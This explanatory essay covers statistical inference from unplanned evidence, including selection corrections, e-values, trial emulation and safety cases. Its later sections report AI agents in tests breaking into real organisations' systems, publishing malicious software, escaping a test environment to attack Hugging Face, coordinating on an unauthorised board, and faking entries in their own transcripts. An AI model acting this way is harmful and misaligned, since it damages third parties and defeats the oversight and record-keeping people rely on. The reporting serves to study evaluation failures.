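Testing self-driving cars presents the same difficulty. In a 2016 report for RAND, an American research organisation, Kalra and Paddock examined whether test-driving could show that the cars are safe. Crashes are common because Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, but the rate per mile is very low. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need more than 12 years to drive that far.

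A car that exactly met this standard would probably fail the test, because it would cause an average of three deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 5% chance of causing none. A car ten times as safe would pass about 74% of the time. The test also takes so long that the developers will have replaced the software before it ends.

Test drives also have a human behind the wheel who can take over, so a record without crashes describes the car and the human together. Developers have to work out afterwards what the car would have done alone. The refund company has the same problem if a clerk approves every refund above 500 dollars. The agent may have tried to make seriously wrong payments that the clerk stopped, and a record of payments that went wrong won't include those attempts.

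### Conservative Bayesian inference

A clean operating history is more useful to someone who already has some reason to trust the system. Safety engineers can combine that reason with the history cautiously by using conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a prior that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and people can easily choose one they don't believe, as in the contrast agent example. The conservative version requires only one or two beliefs that the assessor can defend. It then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

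Suppose the refund company tested the agent well enough before launch to be 50% confident that it fails in no more than one task in 1,000. The company has no idea how likely each higher rate is. After 400 clean transcripts, how confident can it be that the agent fails in fewer than one task in 100?

The least favourable prior puts the good half of the probability at one in 1,000, the highest rate that counts as good. It puts the other half at one in 100, where the company's claim is barely false and a clean record is as likely as a false claim can make it. The chance of 400 clean transcripts is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 0.67, in the good case and 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 0.018, in the bad one. The company's confidence is therefore at least 0.67/(0.67 + 0.018), or about 97%, since other priors consistent with its starting belief would give a higher figure.

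This is about the best that a company can do with a clean history, and it is an impressive gain from one modest belief. But the company gets no extra confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, because the other half of the probability could lie just above that rate, where a clean record is almost as likely. Its confidence that the agent fails in fewer than one task in 500 rises only from 50% to 60%.

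The method makes conservative assumptions about the prior, but it still assumes that someone chose the 400 tasks fairly and noticed every failure. If the engineers noticed only 30% of failures, the company's confidence in its original claim falls from 97% to 75%. The company also has to justify the initial 50%. If it can't defend any belief about how good the agent was before launch, the method can't give it any confidence afterwards.

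### Six breaches in 141,006 runs

Anthropic had a large set of test records that looked clean until July 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests, according to Fortune (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

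Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found that in six of them Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. It began the review on July 23 and had identified three incidents by the end of the next day. The earliest incidents dated from April. In each case, Anthropic had asked Claude to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information, and had told it that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that ran the tests.

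In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the company was real and stopped.

Six of the 141,006 runs contained breaches, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 400 runs chosen at random would have had a 98% chance of finding none, even if she could recognise every breach. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, she would have needed to read about 55,000. Waiting for complaints wouldn't have worked either, since the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

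Anthropic found the breaches quickly because it knew from OpenAI's report what to look for. A search for signs of internet access can cover a huge number of runs but may miss misconduct that leaves other signs, so a clean result applies only to failures that involve internet access. Anthropic acknowledged that it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly before July. It also said it was discussing an outside review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts and could check whether Anthropic's search had missed anything.

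## Which losses can a later analysis repair?

Anthropic could find six breaches that nobody had noticed because it had kept the records of its old runs. Other organisations with unplanned evidence can go back to their records too, and people often call this reconstructing the procedure. The phrase covers three different activities:

- finding out what procedure people actually followed
- applying a better procedure to results that people have already seen
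- writing a new plan and applying it to data that nobody has examined

Reconstructing how an evaluation was done helps others judge how strong the evidence was, but does not make it stronger. Reanalyzing old results with a better procedure replaces a misleading number with a more accurate one, which is usually less impressive. A later analysis can provide a new test only if it applies a new plan to data nobody has examined, which requires someone to have stored such data.

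### Finding out what people did

One of the refund company's engineers opened every fiftieth transcript and never told anyone. Suppose she read 80 of the 400 transcripts, and the company's server recorded that she opened numbers 50, 100, 150 and so on, up to 4,000. Nobody would produce that sequence by choosing transcripts that looked quick to read. The company can therefore treat her 80 transcripts as roughly a random sample of the first 4,000 tasks, unless something about the tasks also repeats every fifty. If she noticed every serious failure and found none, the upper limit on the failure rate for those tasks is about 3.7%.

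That is too high to support the company's claim, but it is a valid limit on a rate, and nobody could have drawn one from the file before. Her evidence was just as strong before somebody checked the server, but outsiders had no way to tell. The same server record might show that a colleague opened only transcripts shorter than a page. The company would then know exactly what he did, but his finding no problems would still provide no evidence about disputes, which produce long transcripts.

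The server doesn't record what the engineer counted as a serious failure, but the company can have someone else score the same 80 transcripts and compare the results. It should trust records made at the time more than anyone's memory, because an engineer who knows that the transcripts were clean may sincerely remember choosing them more carefully than she did.

### Correcting for many comparisons

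Researchers who know how many comparisons they made can correct for them afterwards. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For the 20 outcomes in the hormone study, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0025. If the therapy does nothing, each outcome has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one can't exceed 20 times that, or 5%. The 64% figure depends on the doubtful assumption that the outcomes are independent, but this limit holds however closely they are related.

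Correcting for 20 outcomes makes real effects harder to detect. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a given effect at the 0.05 threshold has only about a 41% chance at 0.0025. If the outcomes nearly duplicate each other, most of that loss is unnecessary.

A Bonferroni correction requires the number of comparisons. With a threshold of 0.05, a p-value of 0.002 is still significant after 20 comparisons, because 20 × 0.002 is 0.04, but not after 60. If nobody remembers the number, researchers can calculate the most comparisons that would leave the result significant, then judge whether they could have made more. That maximum is 25 for a p-value of 0.002. For a p-value of 0.00001 it is 5,000, so they don't need an exact count.

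Choosing the best of several candidates causes a further problem, because the highest score is usually partly luck. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reviews statistical methods for questions that people chose after seeing the data. In one of its simulations, researchers measure several candidates and calculate an ordinary 90% interval for whichever scored highest. The interval was far less reliable when the candidates were all equally good, containing the winner's true value less than 1% of the time, compared with 89% when one candidate really was much better than the rest.

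A Bonferroni correction widens the intervals enough that they contain the true value as often as they should on average, but not in every case. In a simulation with one truly better candidate, the corrected 90% intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate won. If the refund company tries several sets of instructions for its agent and launches the one with the best score, it will be most overconfident about its choice when another set is actually better.

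### Correcting for selective reporting

Suppose the company compares a new version of the agent with the old one and gets a z-score of 2.2 in favour of the new version, meaning the result is 2.2 standard errors from zero. The one-sided p-value, which counts only results in favour of the new version, is about 0.014. But the company would not have reported a score below 1.96.

If the versions are equally good, 2.5% of comparisons will pass 1.96 by luck, and about 1.4% will reach 2.2. So among the results the company would report, about 56% would look at least this good. For someone who sees only reported results, the p-value is 0.56.

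*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) shows that this correction works for most p-values in common use. If people report a result only when its p-value is below some threshold, readers can divide the p-value by that threshold, here 0.0139/0.025. With this threshold, the corrected value falls below 0.05 only if the z-score is above about 3.02. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) explains that with a reporting threshold of 0.05, the original p-value must be below 0.0025 for the corrected value to fall below 0.05. This is also the Bonferroni threshold for 20 comparisons. If there are no real effects, a researcher who reports only results below 0.05 will need 20 attempts on average to get one.

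Sood's method can also handle more complicated rules, as long as somebody knows them. Suppose the company reports every score above 1.96 and a random fifth of the others. The corrected p-value for a score of 2.2 is then about 0.06. If the company reports half of the others, the p-value is about 0.03. How strong the evidence from a score is therefore depends on a reporting rule that readers rarely know.

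Statisticians disagree about whether every selected result needs this correction. *Sampling models for selective inference* (2025) traces the disagreement to different approaches to inference. Suppose a better agent would produce a z-score of 2.8 on average. A score of 2.2 is about nine times as probable with such an agent as with one that is no better. If the company ran only one comparison and would have disclosed running it whatever the result, a Bayesian can use that ratio without correction, because the score already determines whether it passed 1.96.

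But suppose the company reran the comparison with new tasks until a score passed 1.96, and reported only that score. It was then certain to report a passing score eventually, whether or not the new version is better. A better agent would usually pass by a wide margin and one that is no better would usually only just pass, so a score of 2.2 now favours "no better" by about 3.4 to one. A Bayesian and an error statistician would both want to know about the unreported runs.

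Selected results can still provide evidence after a correction for selection. Sood combined each of 92 published psychology studies with other researchers' attempt to repeat it, and corrected the original results for the likelihood that journals had published them because they were statistically significant. Of the 92 combined results, 47 were significant, compared with 34 when Sood used only the repeat studies.

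### Running every defensible analysis

Flexible analysis is harder to correct because researchers rarely have a list of the choices they would have made if the data had looked different. They can instead run every analysis they could reasonably have chosen. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen and colleagues (2016) call this a "multiverse analysis" and try it on two published studies of whether women's religious and political attitudes change over the menstrual cycle.

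In the original analysis of 275 women, single women appeared less religious at the fertile time of their cycle, and women in relationships appeared more religious (p = 0.012). The researchers had to decide which days counted as fertile, how to estimate the start of the next period, who counted as single, and whether to exclude women with irregular cycles or uncertain dates. Steegen and colleagues listed alternatives for each choice, mostly from the same researchers' earlier papers, and found 120 consistent combinations. Only seven gave a p-value below 0.05. If there were no effect, about six would do so on average, though the number could vary a lot because every combination uses data from the same women.

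The second study had 502 women and 210 possible versions. The result for religiosity was significant in 42% of the versions, and the result for social attitudes in 49%. For social attitudes, most of the disagreement came from one questionnaire item. Some women had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe someone single or someone in a relationship. The result was nearly always significant if the analysis counted these women as single, and almost never if it counted them as in relationships. A clearer question would have avoided this ambiguity, but no later analysis can determine what each woman meant.

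If the researchers had preregistered one of these versions, they could not have picked it for its result. Readers would still not have known that most of the other versions gave a different result, so this kind of analysis is useful even for a planned study.

Researchers choose the list of versions after the fact, however, and Steegen and colleagues concede that the exercise is "inherently subjective". Suppose the refund agent's failure rate is below one in 100 only if skipped approvals don't count as failures. With one version that counts them and one that doesn't, half of the versions support the company's claim. The company could then add three versions that ignore skipped approvals and differ only in how they treat duplicate complaints. Four of the five versions would now support the claim, without any new evidence about the agent. Even a list made beforehand involves judgement. Gringras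 registered 29 open choices, but the main set of 18 versions varied only three.

Counting significant versions isn't a proper test either, because the versions overlap. *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) adds a way to test all the versions together. For example, researchers can shuffle which participants belong to which group, rerun every version, and repeat this many times to see how often chance alone produces a set of results this favourable. Simonsohn and his colleagues applied the method to three findings from two papers and found one robust, one weak and one not robust at all. Shuffling accounts for the overlap between the listed versions, but it can't account for versions that somebody left off the list.

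### Betting against a hypothesis

Engineers who stopped reading transcripts when they ran out of time, or when the record looked good, had no stopping rule for a later analysis to recover. E-values, which measure evidence against a hypothesis, often remain valid no matter how someone decided to stop. They are easiest to understand as the winnings from a bet against the hypothesis.

Suppose the company wants to reject the hypothesis that its agent fails seriously in at least one task in 100. An engineer starts with one dollar and bets against this hypothesis as she reads transcripts drawn at random. Each clean transcript multiplies her money by 1.0091, and each serious failure cuts it to a tenth. If the agent fails in exactly one task in 100, she will have on average 0.99 × 1.0091 + 0.01 × 0.1 dollars after one transcript, which is about one dollar. If the agent fails more often than that,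 she will lose money on average. If her money nevertheless grows to many times what she started with, that is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

Her money is the e-value. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2022) defines an e-value as a number that can't be negative and that averages at most one if the hypothesis is true. The two multipliers are likelihood ratios for a failure rate of one in 1,000 against one in 100. As with the 1/k bound, her chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20 if the hypothesis is true, so she can stop at any point and reject the hypothesis at the 5% level if she has 20 dollars.

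She would need 332 clean transcripts in a row to reach 20 dollars, compared with 299 in a test whose size the company fixed beforehand. In return for the extra 33 transcripts, she can recover from a bad result. If she finds one serious failure, she can keep reading and will reach 20 dollars after a total of 586 clean transcripts. With the fixed test, a single failure means that the agent hasn't passed, and the company can't keep reading transcripts until it does. *Safe Testing* (2019) compares an ordinary significance test to an all-or-nothing bet. At the 5% level, the bettor either multiplies her money by 20 or loses all of it and has nothing left to bet on further data.

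Grünwald is mainly interested in another advantage of e-values, which is that people can decide what to do after they see the evidence. Suppose that, if the hypothesis is true, a mild action causes 20 units of harm, a drastic one 100 and an extreme one 500, and the decision-makers want to keep the average harm from such mistakes to one unit. If they use an ordinary p-value and consider drastic actions only after a striking result, the average harm in Grünwald's example is three times what they intended. With an e-value, they can choose any action whose harm is at most the e-value times their limit, and the average stays within the limit however the choice of actions came about. The refund company might want this if a very clean sample leads it to consider removing the clerk who approves large refunds.

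The bettor still has to choose the terms of each bet before she knows how it will turn out. Suppose one of 400 transcripts contains a failure. Under the rule above, she finishes with about $3.70. If she knows which transcript it is and skips that bet, she finishes with about $37. The company also needs to fix the hypothesis, the definition of a serious failure, the method of drawing transcripts and its limit on the average loss from mistakes before the data come in.

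The freedom to stop has limits too. It doesn't cover an engineer who glances at the next transcript, stops because it looks bad, and leaves that result out of the e-value. Grünwald says that e-values can often, but not always, accommodate an unknown stopping rule. E-values can also be less precise. In one of his examples, the interval for an average is about 1.4 times as wide as the usual one, so it takes almost twice as much data to get the same width.

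Someone who hadn't seen the company's 400 results could still choose a betting rule and apply it to them in the order the engineers read them. The missing stopping rule would then matter much less. But the calculation assumes a random draw, and the engineers picked those transcripts for convenience or suspicion. If they picked easy cases, an agent that fails one task in 100 would make the bettor rich much more often than one time in 20.

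### What re-analysis can't recover

A correction needs information about what went wrong, and some kinds of information are gone for good.

- **Cases that nobody recorded.** Suppose a fault deleted 30 of 1,000 transcripts, and the other 970 are clean. The failure rate for the 1,000 tasks could be anything from zero to 3%. If nobody knows how many transcripts the fault deleted, even that upper limit disappears. Customers who had a problem and never complained leave no record that anyone could count.
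- **An unknown number of attempts.** Neufeld and colleagues point out that a correction for selection requires a formal statement of the selection rule, which an improvised and unrecorded search can't provide. If the refund company's notes describe one afternoon of attacks, there may have been one afternoon or five. The company can calculate how many attempts a result would survive, but if the answer is three, that won't reassure anyone.
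- **Scores from people who knew the desired answer.** Knowing what the company hoped to find may have led a reader to excuse one failure in 20, or half of them. No formula can correct the scores without knowing which. If the transcripts still exist, someone else can score them again. The tester's note that she "found nothing" can't be rescored unless the company kept a record of the attacks.

Even a correction made with full information may yield only an imprecise estimate. Neufeld and colleagues explain that when a candidate narrowly beat its nearest rival, a correct interval for its true value can be extremely wide. Choosing the candidate used most of the information in the data, leaving little for estimating how good it is.

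Another method in their review is sample splitting, which tests a claim on data that played no part in choosing it. Researchers can explore one part of their data however they like and then test the resulting claim on the other part with ordinary methods. This corrects for the number of attempts even if nobody recorded it, but it requires a second part of the data that wasn't used to choose the claim. Statisticians can sometimes create one by adding random noise to a measurement in a way that divides it into two independent pieces. Adding noise this way doesn't work for a single yes-or-no result, such as whether a refund failed.

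### A new sample from old logs

The refund company may be able to gather better evidence than its file contains. Suppose it has stored transcripts of 100,000 tasks, and nobody has read any except the 400 in the file and the one behind the customer's complaint. It can write a plan now, draw 299 of the unread transcripts at random, and have them scored by people who don't know what result the company wants.

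If the agent failed in at least one in 100 of those tasks, the chance that all 299 sampled transcripts would be clean is no more than 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A clean sample would therefore reject a failure rate of 1% or more at the 5% level, provided that the scorers miss nothing. The failures don't have to be independent, because the randomness comes from the draw. If the agent mishandled every refund for the same cancelled concert, each of those transcripts would still be as likely to be drawn as any other. The calculation therefore needs no correction for similar cases, as long as the claim is only about the stored tasks.

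The company should calculate its chances of passing before it commits to this test. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks would pass about 74% of the time, and one that fails once in 200 would pass only 22% of the time, although both meet the company's claim. If the company instead draws 473 transcripts and allows one failure, the better agent's chance of passing rises to about 92%, and the risk of passing an agent with a 1% failure rate stays below 5%. The company has to choose between these tests before anyone reads a transcript.

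Employees can easily guess what their employer hopes to find, so blind scoring takes some care. The company could use outside scorers and mix in 20 transcripts with known failures, such as double payments by an old version of the agent. The scorers would then have no reason to assume that every transcript is clean, and the company would learn how often they notice a failure. If they catch 16 of the 20, their detection rate is roughly 80%, and the company needs about 373 clean transcripts instead of 299. The scorers should also see the bank's payment records, because a double payment may leave no trace in the conversation.

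This can count as a test planned in advance even though all 100,000 tasks have already succeeded or failed. Peirce's rule was to name the property before drawing the sample, and he didn't require the events to lie in the future. His poets had all been dead for years, but a second sample of poets would still have tested his pattern, because he had found it without looking at the ages of the poets in that sample. Similarly, the results of the unread tasks can't have influenced the company's claim, its definition of failure or its choice of transcripts if nobody knew those results when the company settled all three.

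For the same reason, the company can use its old file freely when it writes the plan. It can take the definition of a serious failure from the customer's complaint. Even if the company chose "one in 100" because the 400 transcripts looked good, the new sample is a separate test of that claim.

The people writing the plan must not know the results in the unread transcripts, though, and they can learn about those results without opening a transcript. If a manager has seen monthly complaint totals and limits the sample to months with few complaints, the results have influenced the plan. The company should check its server records to see who has read which transcripts, then give the plan to an outsider, who should draw the sample. Otherwise, the company could secretly draw ten samples and report a clean one, which would give an agent with a 1% failure rate about a 40% chance of passing.

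A clean sample shows how the agent did on the stored tasks, but the company presumably wants to know how the agent will do on future ones. Suppose 90% of the transcripts come from an old version that failed in 0.5% of tasks, and the rest from the current version, which fails in 4%. The overall rate is 0.85%, so the company's claim is true of the logs but badly wrong about the agent that customers now use. The company can avoid this error by sampling only the current version's transcripts, but it will need a new sample after the next update.

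The new sample also can't cover conditions that are missing from the logs, such as determined attacks by thieves or large refunds made without a clerk's approval. The company can plan a good test of either, but it will have to collect new data to run it.

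## How well have procedures reconstructed after the fact worked?

The refund company can write a sound plan for its unread transcripts, but it has no independent way to check the answer. Medical researchers can sometimes check theirs by applying a new procedure to old health records and comparing the result with a randomised trial of the same treatment. Engineers and AI investigators have also applied procedures to evidence that already existed, in one case with disastrous results.

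### Writing the protocol of a trial that nobody ran

Randomised trials assign treatment by chance, but outside them patients and doctors choose it, so people who take a drug may differ in many ways from those who don't. Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, advise researchers who have only health records to write the protocol of the trial they would have liked to run, then follow it as closely as the records allow. They call the imagined trial the "target trial" and the analysis an emulation of it.

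Their example asks whether taking estrogen plus progestin after menopause changes a woman's risk of breast cancer over five years. The protocol has seven parts:

- Eligibility. The women are within five years of menopause, have never had cancer and haven't taken hormones in the past two years. Researchers can't use anything that happened later to decide who belongs in the study.
- Treatment strategies. A woman either starts the therapy and stays on it, unless she develops certain illnesses, or doesn't take it.
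- Assignment. A trial would assign women at random. Researchers with records have to adjust for differences between women who started the therapy and women who didn't, for example by matching women with similar histories.
- Follow-up. This runs from assignment until breast cancer, death, loss of contact or the end of five years.
- Outcome. Researchers look for diagnoses of breast cancer. They have to check what the records mean, because an insurance code for breast cancer may show only that a doctor ordered a test for it.
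- Comparison. The question may be about starting the therapy or about staying on it.
- Analysis. The plan explains how to calculate the effect, including how to adjust for women who change treatment or drop out.

Researchers also have to choose when follow-up starts for each person, and a bad choice can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose 1,000 patients qualify for a drug that does nothing. In the first year, 100 die before anybody has started taking it. Half of the 900 survivors then start, and 10% of each half die in the second year. If researchers sort the patients by whether they ever took the drug, 45 of 450 users died (10%), compared with 145 of 550 non-users (26%). The drug seems to save lives only because patients had to survive the first year to become users. If follow-up starts at the beginning of the second year, when survivors either start the drug or don't, the death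 rate is 10% in both groups.

*Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016) describes immortal time bias as an error that researchers bring on themselves. Writing the target trial's protocol prevents it because no real trial could assign patients to a group according to what they did a year later.

Researchers who write a protocol afterward can't use it to recover facts that nobody recorded. If healthier women were more likely to choose hormones, and the records don't show how healthy each woman was, the comparison between users and non-users stays unfair. Researchers can look for signs of this by checking an outcome that the treatment shouldn't affect. For example, if hormones appear to prevent pneumonia, the groups probably differ in something other than hormone use.

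Hernán and Robins also expect researchers to revise the protocol as they learn which trials the records can support. These revisions do no harm as long as the researchers look only at how many patients qualify and how well the records describe them. If they also see which treatment did better, they can choose the target trial based on its result.

### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Hormone therapy was an early test of this approach. Observational studies had suggested that it protected women against heart disease, but in 2002 a large randomised trial, the Women's Health Initiative, reported more heart disease among women who took estrogen plus progestin.

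The older studies compared women who were already taking hormones with women who had never taken them. Hernán and Robins explain how this comparison could have hidden an early risk. If the therapy raises the risk soon after a woman starts it, the most vulnerable women may have fallen ill before the study began, leaving users who were unusually resistant to its effects.

In *Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments* (2008), Hernán and colleagues reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study, one source of the reassuring results. The nurses answered questionnaires every two years. The researchers started a new emulated trial at each questionnaire and compared women who had just begun the therapy with women who hadn't. In the first two years, the women who began it developed coronary heart disease at 1.42 times the rate of the others (95% interval 0.92 to 2.20). Over the whole follow-up,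 the ratio was 0.96.

The apparent protection had mostly gone and the early risk had appeared, though the interval is wide enough to include no effect. The long-term ratio still differed from the trial's ratio of about 1.24. The researchers attributed most of the gap to longer follow-up and a larger share of women close to menopause. This explanation may be right, but they already knew the trial's result when they looked for it. Their main correction was to follow people from the start of treatment, as every trial does. It is easier to trust because anyone could see, without knowing the trial's result, that the older studies hadn't done this.

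### Thirty-two trials

*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports on 32 attempts by the RCT-DUPLICATE project to emulate randomized trials. These show more about how often the method works than one successful reanalysis can. The team used three American insurance databases and sought balance between treatment groups on more than 100 characteristics. It checked whether there were enough patients before registering each protocol, and compared outcomes between treatments only afterwards.

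The team measured agreement with the trials in several ways. It also divided the 32 emulations into two groups of 16, based on whether they could closely follow the trial's design.

| Measure of agreement | All 32 | Closer 16 | Less close 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sets of results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion on statistical significance, at least in part | 75% | 94% | 56% |
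| Database estimate within the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

The 66% is better than it looks, because even if two equally large trials tested the same treatment on the same kind of patient, the estimate from one would fall within the other's 95% interval only about 83% of the time. The correlation of 0.82 is less reliable, since removing one or two unusual pairs could move it anywhere from 0.44 to 0.86. The team had also picked trials that seemed possible to emulate, so the results don't show how well emulation would work for a typical trial.

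In the worst disagreement, the IMPACT trial found that patients with chronic lung disease who received the treatment had bad outcomes at 0.85 times the rate of the comparison group. The database study found a ratio of 1.13. Patients in the trial had to stop their usual medication when they were assigned to a group, which can temporarily worsen their condition. Doctors don't normally require this, so the insurance records couldn't show its effects. The database study may have reasonably estimated how the treatment compares when patients don't have to stop their medication this way.

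The team defined "close" after doing the emulations, so the difference between the two halves of the table could partly reflect the definition it chose. Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, looked at 29 of the 32 pairs and found that the team's definition explained only a little of the disagreement. Three differences explained almost all of the disagreement beyond what chance would produce: treatment that began in hospital (which insurance records miss), stopping earlier medication (as in IMPACT), and drugs that take a long time to work. But Heyard and colleagues found these three by comparing 1,024 models on only 29 pairs, and they call the analysis exploratory.

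More emulations have since made it possible to check both findings. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 trial-emulation pairs, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 pairs that met the same definition of closeness, so the definition held up fairly well. Heyard's three differences held up less well. Delayed effects were still associated with poorer agreement, but stopping earlier medication made no detectable difference, and the best model explained only about 10% of the variation.

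On average, the emulations in this review matched their trials almost exactly, but that alone is weak evidence for the method. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* examined 29 reviews of drug studies that mostly hadn't tried to copy a trial, and those studies also came close to trials on average. Individual studies often missed badly in one direction or the other, and a doctor who has only one study of a drug gets no benefit from errors that cancel out across many.

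### Did the researchers know the answer?

Results from 30 of the 32 trials were already available when the team emulated them. Registering the protocols kept the researchers from trying several analyses and keeping the one that matched. But knowing those results could still have influenced which trials they chose to emulate and how they defined the treatments.

Other evidence suggests that the team didn't steer the results very much. According to workshop slides from Duke University (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration could see a record of the work throughout. The team also published its failures, including eight of the 32 emulations that didn't even partly match the trial's conclusion on statistical significance. It checked 35 further outcomes for which doctors already knew the answer, such as a known side effect of one drug, and got the expected result for 83% of them.

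The best test would be to emulate trials that haven't reported yet, which the team did for two trials, CAROLINA and PRONOUNCE. Both emulations agreed with the trials on all three yes-or-no measures, but neither success was very hard to achieve. PRONOUNCE was imprecise, with a 95% interval for the ratio of 0.59 to 2.79. In both cases, the database estimate fell within the trial's interval even before the team matched patients on their characteristics. The two correct predictions are therefore encouraging, but they hardly test whether the matching works.

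The 2026 review doesn't settle the matter either, because almost all of its emulations came after the trial's results were available. Only 17 of its 49 studies had a publicly registered protocol, and Wang and colleagues found no better agreement among those. Registration may be useless, but its benefit could also be hidden. A team that knows a trial's result and hasn't registered a protocol can adjust its analysis until the results match, or leave a disappointing emulation unpublished. Either would raise the apparent agreement of unregistered studies.

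The review also cites an earlier comparison of observational studies published before the matching trials. Those studies found considerably more favorable effects on mortality than the trials later did. Most weren't emulations, so poor design may explain the gap. But researchers who need an emulation because nobody has run a trial also have no trial result to aim at, so they should probably expect somewhat worse agreement than the published record shows.

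### A safety case for an aircraft already in service

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in given conditions. It typically lists the hazards, estimates how likely and serious each one is, and explains how it is controlled. Engineers can write one while they design a system, when a bad finding can still change the design, or for a system that people have used for decades.

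The Nimrod, a British maritime patrol aircraft, entered service with the Royal Air Force in 1969. Work on its safety case ran from 2001 to 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote most of it, a team at the Ministry of Defence completed it, and the technology company QinetiQ served as independent adviser.

On September 2, 2006, the Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to examine the wider causes. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that escaped fuel had probably touched a pipe carrying very hot air. Engineers had created this danger in stages by fitting the original pipe in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and permanently adding equipment for mid-air refuelling in 1989.

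The safety case was the best opportunity to notice the problem, and Haddon-Cave thought a careful one would have prevented the accident. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which led people to treat the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open", meaning that somebody still had to show they were under control, and about 30% "unclassified". It didn't make clear to the ministry how many hazards it had left this way. The ministry's team later rated the fire hazard from the hot pipe as tolerable, and QinetiQ approved work it hadn't properly checked.

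Unlike the people he criticised, Haddon-Cave knew which hazard had probably killed the crew, so he could easily find the entry that mattered in a long hazard list. But they didn't need hindsight to see that so many hazards were still open or unclassified, and that a document in this state couldn't show that the aircraft was safe.

The safety case had the parts of a sound procedure, including a hazard log, risk categories, an independent adviser and formal approval. These support its conclusion only if they would probably have led to a different one for a dangerous aircraft. If engineers would have called the fire risk tolerable whether or not fuel could reach the pipe, the likelihood ratio for their verdict is about 1. Thirty years of flying couldn't make up for this, because some of those years came before the refuelling equipment was fitted and because, as with NASA's eroded O-rings, surviving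 earlier flights doesn't show that there is no danger.

Haddon-Cave still wanted the armed forces to use safety cases, but shorter ones called "risk cases". The new name might make writers a little more likely to look for risks, but it wouldn't help if their employer had already decided that there were none worth fixing.

### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the records at its offices over six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work.

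They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on July 29, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. METR had wanted a full inquiry to also cover the causes in training, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

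At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a sample can show how agents carried out an attack, but it can't be used to estimate how many agents refused to join, because it leaves out most of those that refused. The investigators noted the limits of their data in two early versions of the report. OpenAI then gave them 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used an unauthorised message board, whether or not those agents had attacked anyone. The investigators already had some of these transcripts.

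This larger set made it possible to estimate a rate. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. The figure doesn't apply to OpenAI's agents in general, because only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands the company had launched in these tests took part on the board.

The investigators also checked for missing records. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, they put their overall coverage at a little over 90%.

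At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked. All the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out more convincing ones. Ordinary spot checks depend on transcripts showing what happened, and they may not if an agent has a reason and the ability to alter its transcript.

Three investigators had six days to review more than 1,000 very long transcripts, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The copies made mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them.

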